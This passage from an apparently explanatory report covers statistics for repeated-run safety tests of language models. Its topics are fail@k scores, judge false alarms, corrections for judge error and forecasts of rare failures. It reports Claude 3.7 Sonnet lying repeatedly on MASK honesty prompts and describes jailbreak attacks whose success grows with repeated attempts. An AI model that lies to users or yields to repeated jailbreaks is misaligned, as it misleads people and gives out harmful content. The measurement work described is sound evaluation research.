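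Reducing ten runs to one verdict also discards information about the failure probability, p. Statisticians measure such losses with Fisher information, which limits how precisely any unbiased method can estimate p. Doubling the information halves the lower bound on the estimate's variance.

The number of failures in k independent runs carries information k / [p(1 − p)]. For a yes-or-no verdict that comes up "yes" with probability F, the information is the square of the slope of F with respect to p, divided by F(1 − F). Here F is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). Dividing the verdict's information by that of the full count leaves

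share of information kept = kp(1 − p)^(k − 1) / [1 − (1 − p)^k]

The numerator is the probability of exactly one failure in k runs, and the denominator is the probability of at least one. So the share kept is the chance that a group with any failures has only one. For ten runs it falls quickly as failures become common:

| Failure probability p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information kept at k = 10 | 96% | 59% | 12% | 1% |

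For failures as rare as one in a hundred, the verdict is almost as informative as the count. At p = 0.3, a tester who keeps only the verdicts needs about 80 runs to learn as much about p as the full count gives from ten runs. At p = 0.5, the tester needs about 1,000. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually lied repeatedly on the MASK prompts where it lied at all, P(Lie)@10 discards most of the information from those runs about how often it lies.

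Publishing the counts requires no extra runs, but it doesn't by itself make an unbiased estimate of fail@10 more precise. With exactly ten runs, the yes-or-no verdict is the only unbiased estimate based on the count. To use the rest of the information in the count, a tester has to accept some bias, make an assumption about how p varies across prompts, or add runs.

### Noise from the runs and noise from the prompts

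More runs make the result for each prompt more precise, but they don't add any prompts. A different set of prompts would have given a different score even if the tester knew every failure probability exactly. For the average of single runs, with M prompts drawn at random and n runs of each, the two sources of noise add up as follows:

variance of the average = [variance of p across prompts + average of p(1 − p) / n] / M

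Increasing n reduces only the second term in the bracket. Increasing M reduces both.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* illustrates the difference with a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Each task's success probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the average success rate is 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gives a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure for tasks of this kind is 0.073, almost three times as large. The approximate 95% interval is therefore 34% to 63% rather than 43% to 53%.

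In this example, run noise alone gives a standard error of 0.020, which is the right figure for someone who cares only about these 20 tasks. For someone who wants to know how the agent would do on similar tasks, the right figure is 0.073. The figure of 0.025 is right for neither purpose. Differences between tasks account for about 93% of the variance behind the 0.073 figure, so five times as many runs per task would reduce that standard error only to about 0.071.

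All of this assumes the tasks are a random sample of the kind of task in question. MASK's prompts are not a random sample of ordinary conversations, and extra runs would not correct that.

Run noise matters most for conclusions about individual prompts. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate changed on 417 business tasks after further training, but only 164 of those changes were individually statistically significant at the 95% level. Chance alone would produce around 25 such results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that small improvements reported for coding agents can be about as large as the noise. In its tests, the gap between agents' pass@k and pass^k reached 24.9 points.

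### Spending 15,000 runs

When the total number of runs is fixed, repeating prompts leaves fewer runs for new ones. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for four ways to divide 15,000 runs among randomly drawn prompts. The model in this example lies on 30% of single runs and has a fail@10 of 42%, similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MASK. Results that depend on how the probability of lying varies across prompts assume a Beta distribution that matches these two rates.

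| Prompts | Runs of each | Error of the one-run rate | Error of fail@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 | 0.4 | no unbiased estimate |
| 1,500 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 750 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 375 | 40 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

If the tester only wants the average lying rate, 15,000 different prompts are best. But one-run results barely constrain fail@10, so a tester who needs the ten-run score has to repeat prompts, which triples the error. The error of 1.3 points for 1,500 prompts is the binomial error, the square root of 0.42 × 0.58 / 1,500, because each prompt contributes one yes or no.

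In this example, using more than ten runs per prompt makes both errors larger. The prompts differ so much that halving their number adds more error than the extra runs on the remaining prompts remove. If all prompts had about the same failure probability, extra runs would reduce the error in fail@10 more than extra prompts would.

Testers often can't get more prompts. Running each of MASK's 1,500 prompts 20 times instead of 10 would take twice as much compute and hardly improve the estimate for prompts in general, which would still have an error of about 1.2 points. But the error in the score on these particular 1,500 prompts would fall from about 0.4 to 0.3 points.

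A tester who needs only the ten-run verdict can save money by stopping at the first failure, since later runs can't change the result. On a prompt with p = 0.3, this takes 3.2 runs on average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's MASK results, the Beta distribution fitted earlier implies an average of 6.7 runs per prompt, a saving of a third. But the tester no longer learns whether the model lies on a prompt once in ten runs or every time.

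### When no run fails

If none of the runs fails, the measured failure rate is zero, and putting zero into the variance formula gives an error of zero too. That result is far too confident. A better approach is to ask how high p could be before n safe runs in a row became very unlikely. They occur with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

upper limit for p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

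| Runs without a failure | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for p | 26% | 14% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Ten safe runs are therefore compatible with a prompt that fails about once in four. For larger n the limit is roughly 3/n, which is the earlier rule of 3/p runs turned around. (The limit of 31% mentioned earlier for ten failed attempts at one of AISI's simulated networks is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end.)

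These limits apply to one prompt. A tester who runs 1,500 prompts ten times each and sees no failures can't treat the results as 15,000 independent safe runs and conclude that the average failure rate is below 0.02%. If one prompt in a thousand always failed and the rest never did, the average failure rate would be 0.1%, five times that limit, but a random set of 1,500 prompts would still contain none of the failing ones 22% of the time.

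The cautious calculation uses the number of prompts as the sample size, so 1,500 safe verdicts put fail@10 below 0.2% at 95% confidence. The average failure rate for single runs can't be higher than fail@10, so the same limit applies to it. Repeating the prompts doesn't lower this limit, because 1,500 prompts run once each without a failure would also give 0.2%.

### More runs than k

The most direct way to reduce the noise on each prompt is to make n larger than k. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw 32 responses per problem with one model, twice their largest k of 16, and 128 with another, four times their largest k of 32. For the example prompt with a 10% failure probability, doubling the runs from 10 to 20 reduces the variance of fail@10 by a factor of 2.6, and doubling them again reduces it by a further factor of 2.3. With more doublings, the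 factor approaches the usual two.

Not everyone considers pass@k a noisy score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, recommend it as a way to make the scores of a model steadier during training. For large n, they approximate its variance as

k²(1 − p)^(2(k − 1)) × p(1 − p) / n

where p is the probability of a correct answer. For easy and moderately hard problems, this is much smaller than the variance of a single run, p(1 − p). But a tester could also average the n runs, which would give a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Compared with that average, pass@k multiplies the standard deviation by k(1 − p)^(k − 1). It also multiplies any small difference in p between two models by the same factor. With many runs, noise and signal grow or shrink together, so pass@k has no real advantage in telling the models apart on a given problem.

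Wang and colleagues tested the idea on three models and four benchmarks by checking how consistently the scores rose during training. Pass@16 rose more consistently than the score from a single response in 8 of the 12 cases. Some or all of this improvement may come from using many responses per problem, which a plain average could also use.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Pairing can often make a comparison between two models more precise with much less compute than adding runs. If both models answer the same prompts, a tester can calculate the difference on each prompt and average the differences, so prompts that are hard for both models no longer add noise.

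The business tasks show how large the effect can be. On the 104 travel-booking tasks, the original Qwen model succeeded 53.4% of the time and the further-trained version 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two results had come from separate sets of tasks, the 9.3-point difference would have a standard error of 4.8 points and fall just short of significance. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the standard error is only 1.1 points. Separate sets of tasks would need to be about 19 times as large to reach that precision.

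The same method works for ten-run verdicts. Suppose two models have fail@10 scores of 42% and 39% on the same 1,500 prompts, and their verdicts differ on only 155 prompts, with the first model failing alone on 100 and the second on 55. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be chance. Comparing the verdicts prompt by prompt reduces the standard error to 0.8 points, which makes the difference very unlikely to be chance.

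Pairing requires the results for each prompt, and most publications give only the totals. It also helps less when the models have little in common, because they then fail on different prompts. Developers most often compare two versions of the same model, and in that case there seems to be little reason not to pair the results.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual formula for an interval, plus or minus two standard errors, can be badly wrong on small tests. If one of 20 prompts fails within ten runs, fail@10 is 5%, and the formula gives an interval from −5% to 15%. The exact binomial interval is 0.1% to 25%. A 2025 position paper by Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. According to the summary in *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), the formula often understates the uncertainty,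 and its intervals can extend beyond the range from 0 to 1 or shrink to zero width.

The exact binomial interval fits fail@10 well when each prompt is run ten times, because every prompt then counts as one yes or no. With more runs, the estimate for a single prompt can be a fraction, so the binomial interval no longer applies. The tester can instead resample whole prompts and see how much the score changes, though this works poorly with few prompts.

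Two anonymous manuscripts submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, "Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts" and "Are agent reliability rankings real?", examine the precision of these scores. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, both analyse the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of runs, but neither extends the analysis from single tasks to the score of a whole benchmark. For a random sample of prompts, they therefore leave out the prompt noise, which was the larger part of the uncertainty in the examples above.

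### Starting from a prior

Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability p. In the simplest version, the tester first treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the estimate for a prompt is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The score is the average of these estimates over the prompts, and a closed formula gives its uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues also extend the method to grades and to categories such as refusals, which would suit tests like MASK.

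One study compared pass@k with a Bayesian score by running 11 models 80 times on each problem from four mathematics competitions and checking how many runs per problem it took for the ranking to settle on the final one. On BrUMO, it took an average of 27 runs with the Bayesian score and about 49 with pass@k. On HMMT, it took 44 and about 70. On the other two competitions, pass@k often failed to reach the final ranking at all.

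This comparison favours the Bayesian score by construction. With equal starting probabilities, the score always ranks models in the order of their average success rates, and the final ranking is also the order of average success rates after 80 runs. Pass@k measures something else, so it can rank two models differently even without noise, as it may well do for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B on MASK. The results are good evidence for using the average to find out which model succeeds more often, but they don't show that it can replace fail@10 for someone worried about repeated attempts.

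Hariri and colleagues also recommend against declaring a winner while the two models' intervals overlap. This rule is easy to apply but stricter than necessary. If two models have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when their scores differ by 3.9 times that error, although 2.8 times is enough for significance at the 5% level. Their formula for the probability that a ranking is correct avoids this problem. Neither the rule nor the formula accounts for prompt noise, since both treat the set of questions as fixed.

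Equal starting probabilities are a poor choice for rare failures. After ten safe runs, a prompt's estimated failure probability is 1/12, or 8.3%. If all 1,500 prompts produced ten safe runs each, the estimated average failure rate would be 8.3%, with a 95% interval from about 7.9% to 8.7%. The interval is narrow because the same mistaken starting assumption applies to every prompt, and averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it.

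The method lets testers avoid this by using a more realistic prior, such as one based on an earlier version of the model. With so few runs, the prior matters a great deal. After ten safe runs on a prompt, a uniform prior implies a 48% chance of at least one failure in the next ten, while the Beta distribution fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's MASK results implies about 7%.

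## How judge errors grow with the number of runs

A confidence interval for fail@10 doesn't account for judges' mistakes, and more runs give judges more chances to make one. A single false alarm (a flag on a safe run) is enough to make a prompt count as failed.

Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags each run with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in k runs is then 1 − (1 − f)^k, the same formula as for real failures. The model's fail@10 would be 9.6% if the judge is wrong on 1% of runs, and 40% if it is wrong on 5%. With 100 runs per prompt, the scores would be 63% and 99.4%.

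Error rates of this size are realistic. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six jailbreak judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The lowest false-alarm rates were 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. Over ten independent runs with no real failures, those rates would give a 45% and 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Another judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the unsuccessful jailbreaks. At that rate, fail@10 would be 71% even if the model never failed.

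All of these responses came from jailbreak attempts, and the second set contains no outright refusals. Refusals are easier to judge, so the false-alarm rate on plain harmful requests is probably much lower.

### Missed failures matter less when failures are rare

Judges also miss real failures. If a prompt fails with probability p and the judge misses a share m of failures, the probability that it flags a run is

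q = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

The reported fail@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The table applies this formula to a judge that misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs.

| Failure probability p | True fail@10 | With misses only | With false alarms only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
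| 0.1 | 65% | 57% | 68% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 94% |

When a prompt fails once in a thousand runs, there are 999 safe runs that the judge could wrongly flag for every failure it could miss. If the judge wrongly flags about 1% of safe runs and misses about 20% of failures, the measured failure rate is roughly ten times too high. Misses also have little effect on prompts that fail often, because the judge usually catches one of the other failures.

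The two kinds of error cancel when p = f / (f + m), which is about 4.8% for this judge. The score is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it.

### One set of requests, three scores

The 50 plain requests that Nguyen and colleagues ran on Llama 2 7B, in their October 2026 study, show how much a score can depend on the judge. They scored the answers in three ways. All three methods reported no successes in single runs, but they disagreed widely when each request had 100 answers:

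| Method | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases, where any answer without one counts as a success | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's written criteria | 50% |

Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The phrase search counts such text as a success because it has no refusal phrase, although it would help nobody. Gibberish that appears in one run in fifty will usually appear at least once in a hundred runs.

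An informal manual check put the true share at about 42%. The check relied on one author's subjective judgment, but it suggests that most of the successes found by the Qwen3 judge were real. Without it, the 50% would be hard to interpret, because a judge that wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless answers could produce that score even if all hundred answers to each request were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge independently, and they do not make clear whether it graded all hundred answers to each request or only one chosen by a separate scoring model. If it graded only one, it would have had far fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but it could have missed harmful answers among the other 99.

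### What 86.4% agreement means for Lying@10

MASK's 86.4% agreement with manual labels is based on 150 examples from all models and all types of pressure prompt, so Ren and colleagues had only about five per model. This is reasonable evidence that the pipeline detects lies on single runs, although sampling error alone makes the agreement rate uncertain by about five or six percentage points either way.

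The agreement rate doesn't show how accurate Lying@10 is, because Ren and colleagues don't say how many of the disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed lies. If all of them were false alarms, the pipeline would report a lie in at least 13.6% of runs without one. A model that never lies would then score at least about 77% on Lying@10, assuming independent errors. If all the disagreements were missed lies, the same model would correctly score zero.

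The published scores rule out the worst case for at least one model. As shown earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores of 26.6% for one run and 42.1% for ten would fit a model that always lies on 24.6% of examples and lies 2.6% of the time on the rest. That 2.6% could also consist entirely of random false alarms. If random false alarms were more common than that on every example, the ten-run score would have to be higher than 42.1%. (Allowing for examples without a consistent belief, which can't count as lies, raises this limit to 3.7% at most.)

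So if the 13.6% disagreement rate also applies to Claude, most of the disagreements must be lies the judge missed, or errors concentrated on certain examples. But a small false-alarm rate is still possible, and it could account for the entire rise from one run to ten. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that Claude occasionally lies on prompts where it is usually honest.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered, whether it had lied. When evasions are excluded, its replies agreed with the pipeline 83.6% of the time. This too checks single responses. To validate Lying@10 itself, someone would have to label all ten runs for a sample of examples and compare the resulting ten-run verdicts with the pipeline's.

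### Correcting the score from a labelled sample

If people label a sample of the judge's verdicts, a tester can estimate f and m and solve the formula for q to get the failure rate:

corrected failure rate = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical testing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows where it fails. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The formula divides errors in the estimates by J, so with a weak judge even a small error in f can ruin the result.

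The correction can also fail if the tester measures the judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. Fiedler tested this with judges that marked answers to exam questions as right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with apparent confidence. Another method, PPI++, uses human labels for the model under test and adjusts their average with the judge's verdicts on the rest of the data. It needs new labels for each model but works better with a weak judge.

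Both methods correct an average over single runs, which isn't enough for fail@10 because it also depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If the judge misses no failures and its false alarms are independent and equally likely on every prompt, the share of prompts without a flag is the share without a failure multiplied by (1 − f)^k, where f is the false-alarm rate and k is the number of runs. Dividing by that factor recovers the true share, however the failures are spread. With a reported fail@10 of 42.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the unflagged share is 57.9%. Dividing by 0.904 gives 64.0%, so the corrected fail@10 is 36%.

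To correct the score, the tester needs a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate f. Ten false alarms among 1,000 labelled safe runs are compatible with a rate from 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts the corrected score between 30% and 39%. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for every new attack or defence. This will catch a badly broken judge, but if the judge flags none of 100 safe responses, its false-alarm rate could still be 3%. At that rate, a harmless model would have a fail@10 of 26%.

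If the judge also misses failures, the tester can fit a distribution of failure probabilities that accounts for both of the judge's error rates. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses models of this kind for the related problem of choosing one answer from many, and estimates them from a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 responses per task.

### Rechecking every flagged run

Beyer and colleagues also recommend that people screen flagged responses, especially when a test allows many attempts. This is the most reliable way to remove false alarms, and it takes little time if flags are rare. The reviewer can also stop at the first confirmed failure on each prompt. With 1,500 prompts run ten times each and a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be at most about 150 false alarms to read. Angell and colleagues' experiment had more than three million responses per model, so the same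 rate would produce over 31,000 false alarms for each model.

Reviewers also make mistakes, but these do less damage if they are unrelated to the judge's. If a reviewer wrongly confirms one in twenty of the judge's false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.05%, and fail@10 for a harmless model falls from 9.6% to 0.5%.

Rechecking flagged runs doesn't recover failures the judge missed, so the result is a lower bound if the reviewer is right. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs can show whether the judge misses many failures, but is unlikely to find very rare ones. If one unflagged run in a thousand is a real failure, a reviewer has to read about a thousand to find one.

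*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a reason to recheck flagged responses even if the judge did well in its original validation. People labelled 6,642 responses to harmful requests, after StrongREJECT's judge had flagged every response. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. They would probably do much better on ordinary refusals, which the selection left out, but an any-failure score depends on the flagged responses.

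An alternative that takes less work is to recheck only a sample of flags and multiply the attack success rate by the share that were right. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* did this, the method that had looked strongest in one comparison became the weakest. That method relied on many repeated attempts. However, this correction can go too far when a prompt has several flags. If half of all flags are right, independently of one another, a prompt with one flag has a 50% chance of a real failure, while a prompt with five has a 97% chance. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) allowed for this after two people regraded 400 flagged responses. It found that false alarms often affected results from repeated sampling less than those from a single greedy answer, because most prompts with a success had several harmful responses.

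### Requiring two flags

A stricter rule counts a prompt as failed only if the judge flags at least two of its ten runs. The table shows this rule's effect at different per-run flag probabilities, assuming the runs are independent.

| Chance of a flag per run | At least one flag in ten | At least two flags in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 40% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |

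The rule removes most false alarms when they are rare, but it removes rare real failures just as often. If a model really fails on 1% of runs and the judge is perfect, the score falls from 9.6% to 0.4%. The rule therefore works best for failures that are much more common than false alarms. The resulting score is also no longer fail@10.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first. This is useful if a person then reads them. Otherwise, the tester also has to count the runs needed to collect them, because any judge with random false alarms will eventually flag that many responses even from a model that never fails.

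### When the judge repeats the same mistake

Taking a majority vote of several judges could be an even better remedy if the judges make their mistakes independently. If three such judges each wrongly flag 5% of safe runs, the majority will wrongly flag only 0.7%, and a harmless model's fail@10 will fall from 40% to 7%.

In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of harmful request but consistently contradicted the human labels.

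A judge can also make the same mistake on every run of a prompt. It might flag every response that explains how a scam works, even those meant as warnings. In MASK, wrongly recording a model's belief has the same effect. The table shows how a model that never fails would score if a judge wrongly flagged 5% of its runs. In the last column, any additional judges make the same mistakes.

| Scoring method | False alarms on random runs | False alarms on every run of the same 5% of prompts |
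|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 40% | 5% |
| Two flags needed | 8.6% | 5% |
| Majority of three judges, one flagged run is enough | 7.0% | 5% |
| One flag, corrected for random false alarms | 0% | −59% |

Mistakes that the judge repeats don't accumulate over more runs, so they inflate the plain any-failure score much less than random errors do. But requiring a second flag or adding more judges won't remove them, and the correction for random errors gives an impossible result. A person who rechecks the flags can remove them, unless that person shares the judge's misunderstanding.

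Real judges make both random and repeated errors. The judge in Larsen's study sometimes gave different verdicts on identical responses, so at least some of its errors were random. Testers can measure random errors by having the judge grade the same responses several times. To find repeated errors, they need human labels for several runs of the same prompt.

Asking a judge about the same response several times and taking the majority verdict can increase false alarms. Suppose 6% of safe responses are confusing enough that the judge flags them 70% of the time, and it never flags the rest. A single verdict wrongly flags 4.2% of safe responses, but a majority of nine verdicts flags 5.4%. Majority voting may still be worthwhile if it catches more real failures. Iyengar shows that, with many candidate answers, majority voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if and only if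 it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Wrong solutions that pass the tests

Judge errors also distort best-of-k capability scores, but here accepting a wrong solution makes a model look more capable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this on the Python problems that Chen and colleagues had used for pass@k. They collected at least 200 solutions per problem from each model, then ran those that passed the original tests through a much more thorough set of tests.

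Some of those solutions were wrong, and more attempts don't change the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and the tests accept every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, 83% of accepted solutions are correct. Measured pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, but a user who takes the first solution that passes still gets a wrong one 17% of the time.

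Accepted solutions from weaker models were more often wrong. In some cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts couldn't match one attempt by a stronger model. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts would be best if a wrong solution did harm, such as introducing a hidden bug. The answer was often fewer than ten, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a solution that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

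## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ten runs

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per run will occur once on average in a million requests, and has a 63% chance of occurring at least once. A tester who runs one of these requests ten times has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing it, and would need about three million runs of that request for a 95% chance.

Researchers have tried two ways to estimate how often failures occur when they are too rare to appear in ten runs. Some measure failures that are common enough to count, then use them to predict the rate of rarer ones. Others sample from a version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference.

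### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Attack success rates generally rise with the number of attempts, but how fast they rise is hard to predict. The simple formula discussed earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^k with p set to each request's measured success rate, is very inaccurate when successes are rare. Suppose an attack works on some request once in 1,000 attempts on average. A test of 100 attempts will show no success about 90% of the time, and the formula then predicts that the attack never works, however large k is. If the attack works once in the test, the measured rate is 1%, and the formula predicts near-certain success within 1,000 attempts. Averaged over many such requests, the predicted chance of success within 1,000 attempts is about 10%, while the true chance is 63%.

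Feng and colleagues call their alternative SABER. It fits the Beta distribution described earlier to the number of successes on each request, so a request with no success in 100 attempts counts as one with a low but unknown probability. For large k, the long product for fail@k (where a successful attack is a failure of the model) is close to

fail@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function. The version that worked best in most of their tests starts from the score measured at n attempts and uses only α from the fitted distribution:

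predicted fail@k = 1 − (1 − fail@n) × (n/k)^α

Suppose 40% of requests have produced no failure in 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. About 16% of requests should then produce no failure in 1,000 attempts, so the predicted fail@1000 is about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 100 attempts per request, predicted the success rate at 1,000, and compared the prediction with the rate they measured at 1,000. These are five of the twelve combinations:

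| Attack and model | Judge | Measured at 1,000 | SABER | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini | General language model | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Random letter changes on Llama-3.1-8B | General language model | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
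| Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

Across all twelve cases, SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the simple formula's by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the twelve errors in the results average 1.66.) SABER's prediction was too low in nine cases and too high in two, so its errors mostly make the model look a little safer than it is. SABER's largest error, 6 points, is in the third row of the table.

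Smaller tests also gave useful predictions. For Jailbreak-R1, an attack that uses a reasoning model to rewrite requests, the predicted success rate at 50 attempts, based on ten attempts per request, was 93.05%, compared with a measured 93.3%. With only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose to 2.9 percentage points.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations where the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. By their formula, risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write at one point that it grows quickly. Halving the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, about 6 times as many if α is 0.4 and about 1,000 times if α is 0.1.

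Most of these predictions extrapolate only five or ten times beyond the data. They are good evidence that a Beta distribution fits these attacks over that range. Going from ten runs to a million is a 100,000-fold extrapolation, and these tests don't show that the same curve would still hold.

### Choosing where to spend the runs

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already fitted a Beta distribution to counts in this way, for problem-solving as well as jailbreaks, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They mainly criticised an older method that plots the scores against k on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line through them. They object that this method ignores that the points all come from the same runs, so their errors are related, and that some points are much noisier than others. The curve may also not be straight, at least not yet at the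 values of k that the tester can measure.

To illustrate the last objection, suppose that for k ≥ 10 the share of unsolved problems is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term is larger at k = 10, but it shrinks faster, so the second makes up most of the share at large k. The share is 16.9% at k = 10 and 7.2% at k = 100. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 1.3% at k = 10,000, about a third of the true share of 4.0%.

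Kazdan and colleagues then ask which problems should get the runs. If a tester knew every success probability p, the number of runs that minimises the variance of a simple estimate of pass@k would be proportional to

√[p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)]

A problem should get the most runs when p, the model's chance of solving it in one run, is 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, a problem that the model solves once in 2,000 runs should get about 3,000 times as many runs as one that it solves once in 100. The model will almost certainly solve the easier problem within 1,000 runs, so a more precise estimate of its p would hardly change the prediction.

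Testers don't know p in advance, so the practical version gives each new run to the problem that looks hardest so far, choosing the one with the fewest attempts. The Beta fit can handle the unequal numbers of runs.

They used between 1 and 100 runs per problem on average to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000, and checked the predictions against 10,000 separate runs per problem. They report errors no larger than those of the older methods for every model, k and budget they tried. It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from the choice of problems, because they found that effect hard to isolate in their real data and relied on simulations. In the simulations, the choice of problems helped most when nearly all problems were easy and a few were very hard.

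In a safety test, most prompts may produce no failures in the first few runs, so the results don't show which of them are more likely to fail. But over 1,000 more runs, a prompt that fails 5% of the time is practically certain to fail at least once, while one that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 10% chance of doing so.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes ranking prompts that have had no failures by their wording, their meaning and their relation to other prompts, and giving more runs to those that resemble prompts the model has already failed on. This can only work if similar prompts tend to have similar failure probabilities, and it would tend to overlook a prompt unlike all the known failures.

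### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

SABER and the method of Kazdan and colleagues predict the effect of running the same prompts more times. But a public model constantly receives new prompts, and one may be far riskier than any tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one they tested.

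Their forecast needs the failure probability of each test prompt, even if it is tiny. It turns each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, although p can't exceed 1. Extending a trend in the scores therefore never gives a probability above 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, supplies the trend. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of only three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues argue that their scores should follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The highest score to expect among n prompts then increases by a fixed amount each time n is multiplied by ten. Adding a fixed amount to the score multiplies −log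 p by a fixed factor, so if Q(n) is the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−γ)

for some positive constants C and γ. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is two thirds of its earlier size. Reducing it by the same factor for each further step gives the forecast:

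| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

In this example, running each of 1,000 test prompts once would probably produce no failures, but a set of 100,000 prompts would include one that fails about once in 60 runs.

The main experiment covered instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers then made forecasts for four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

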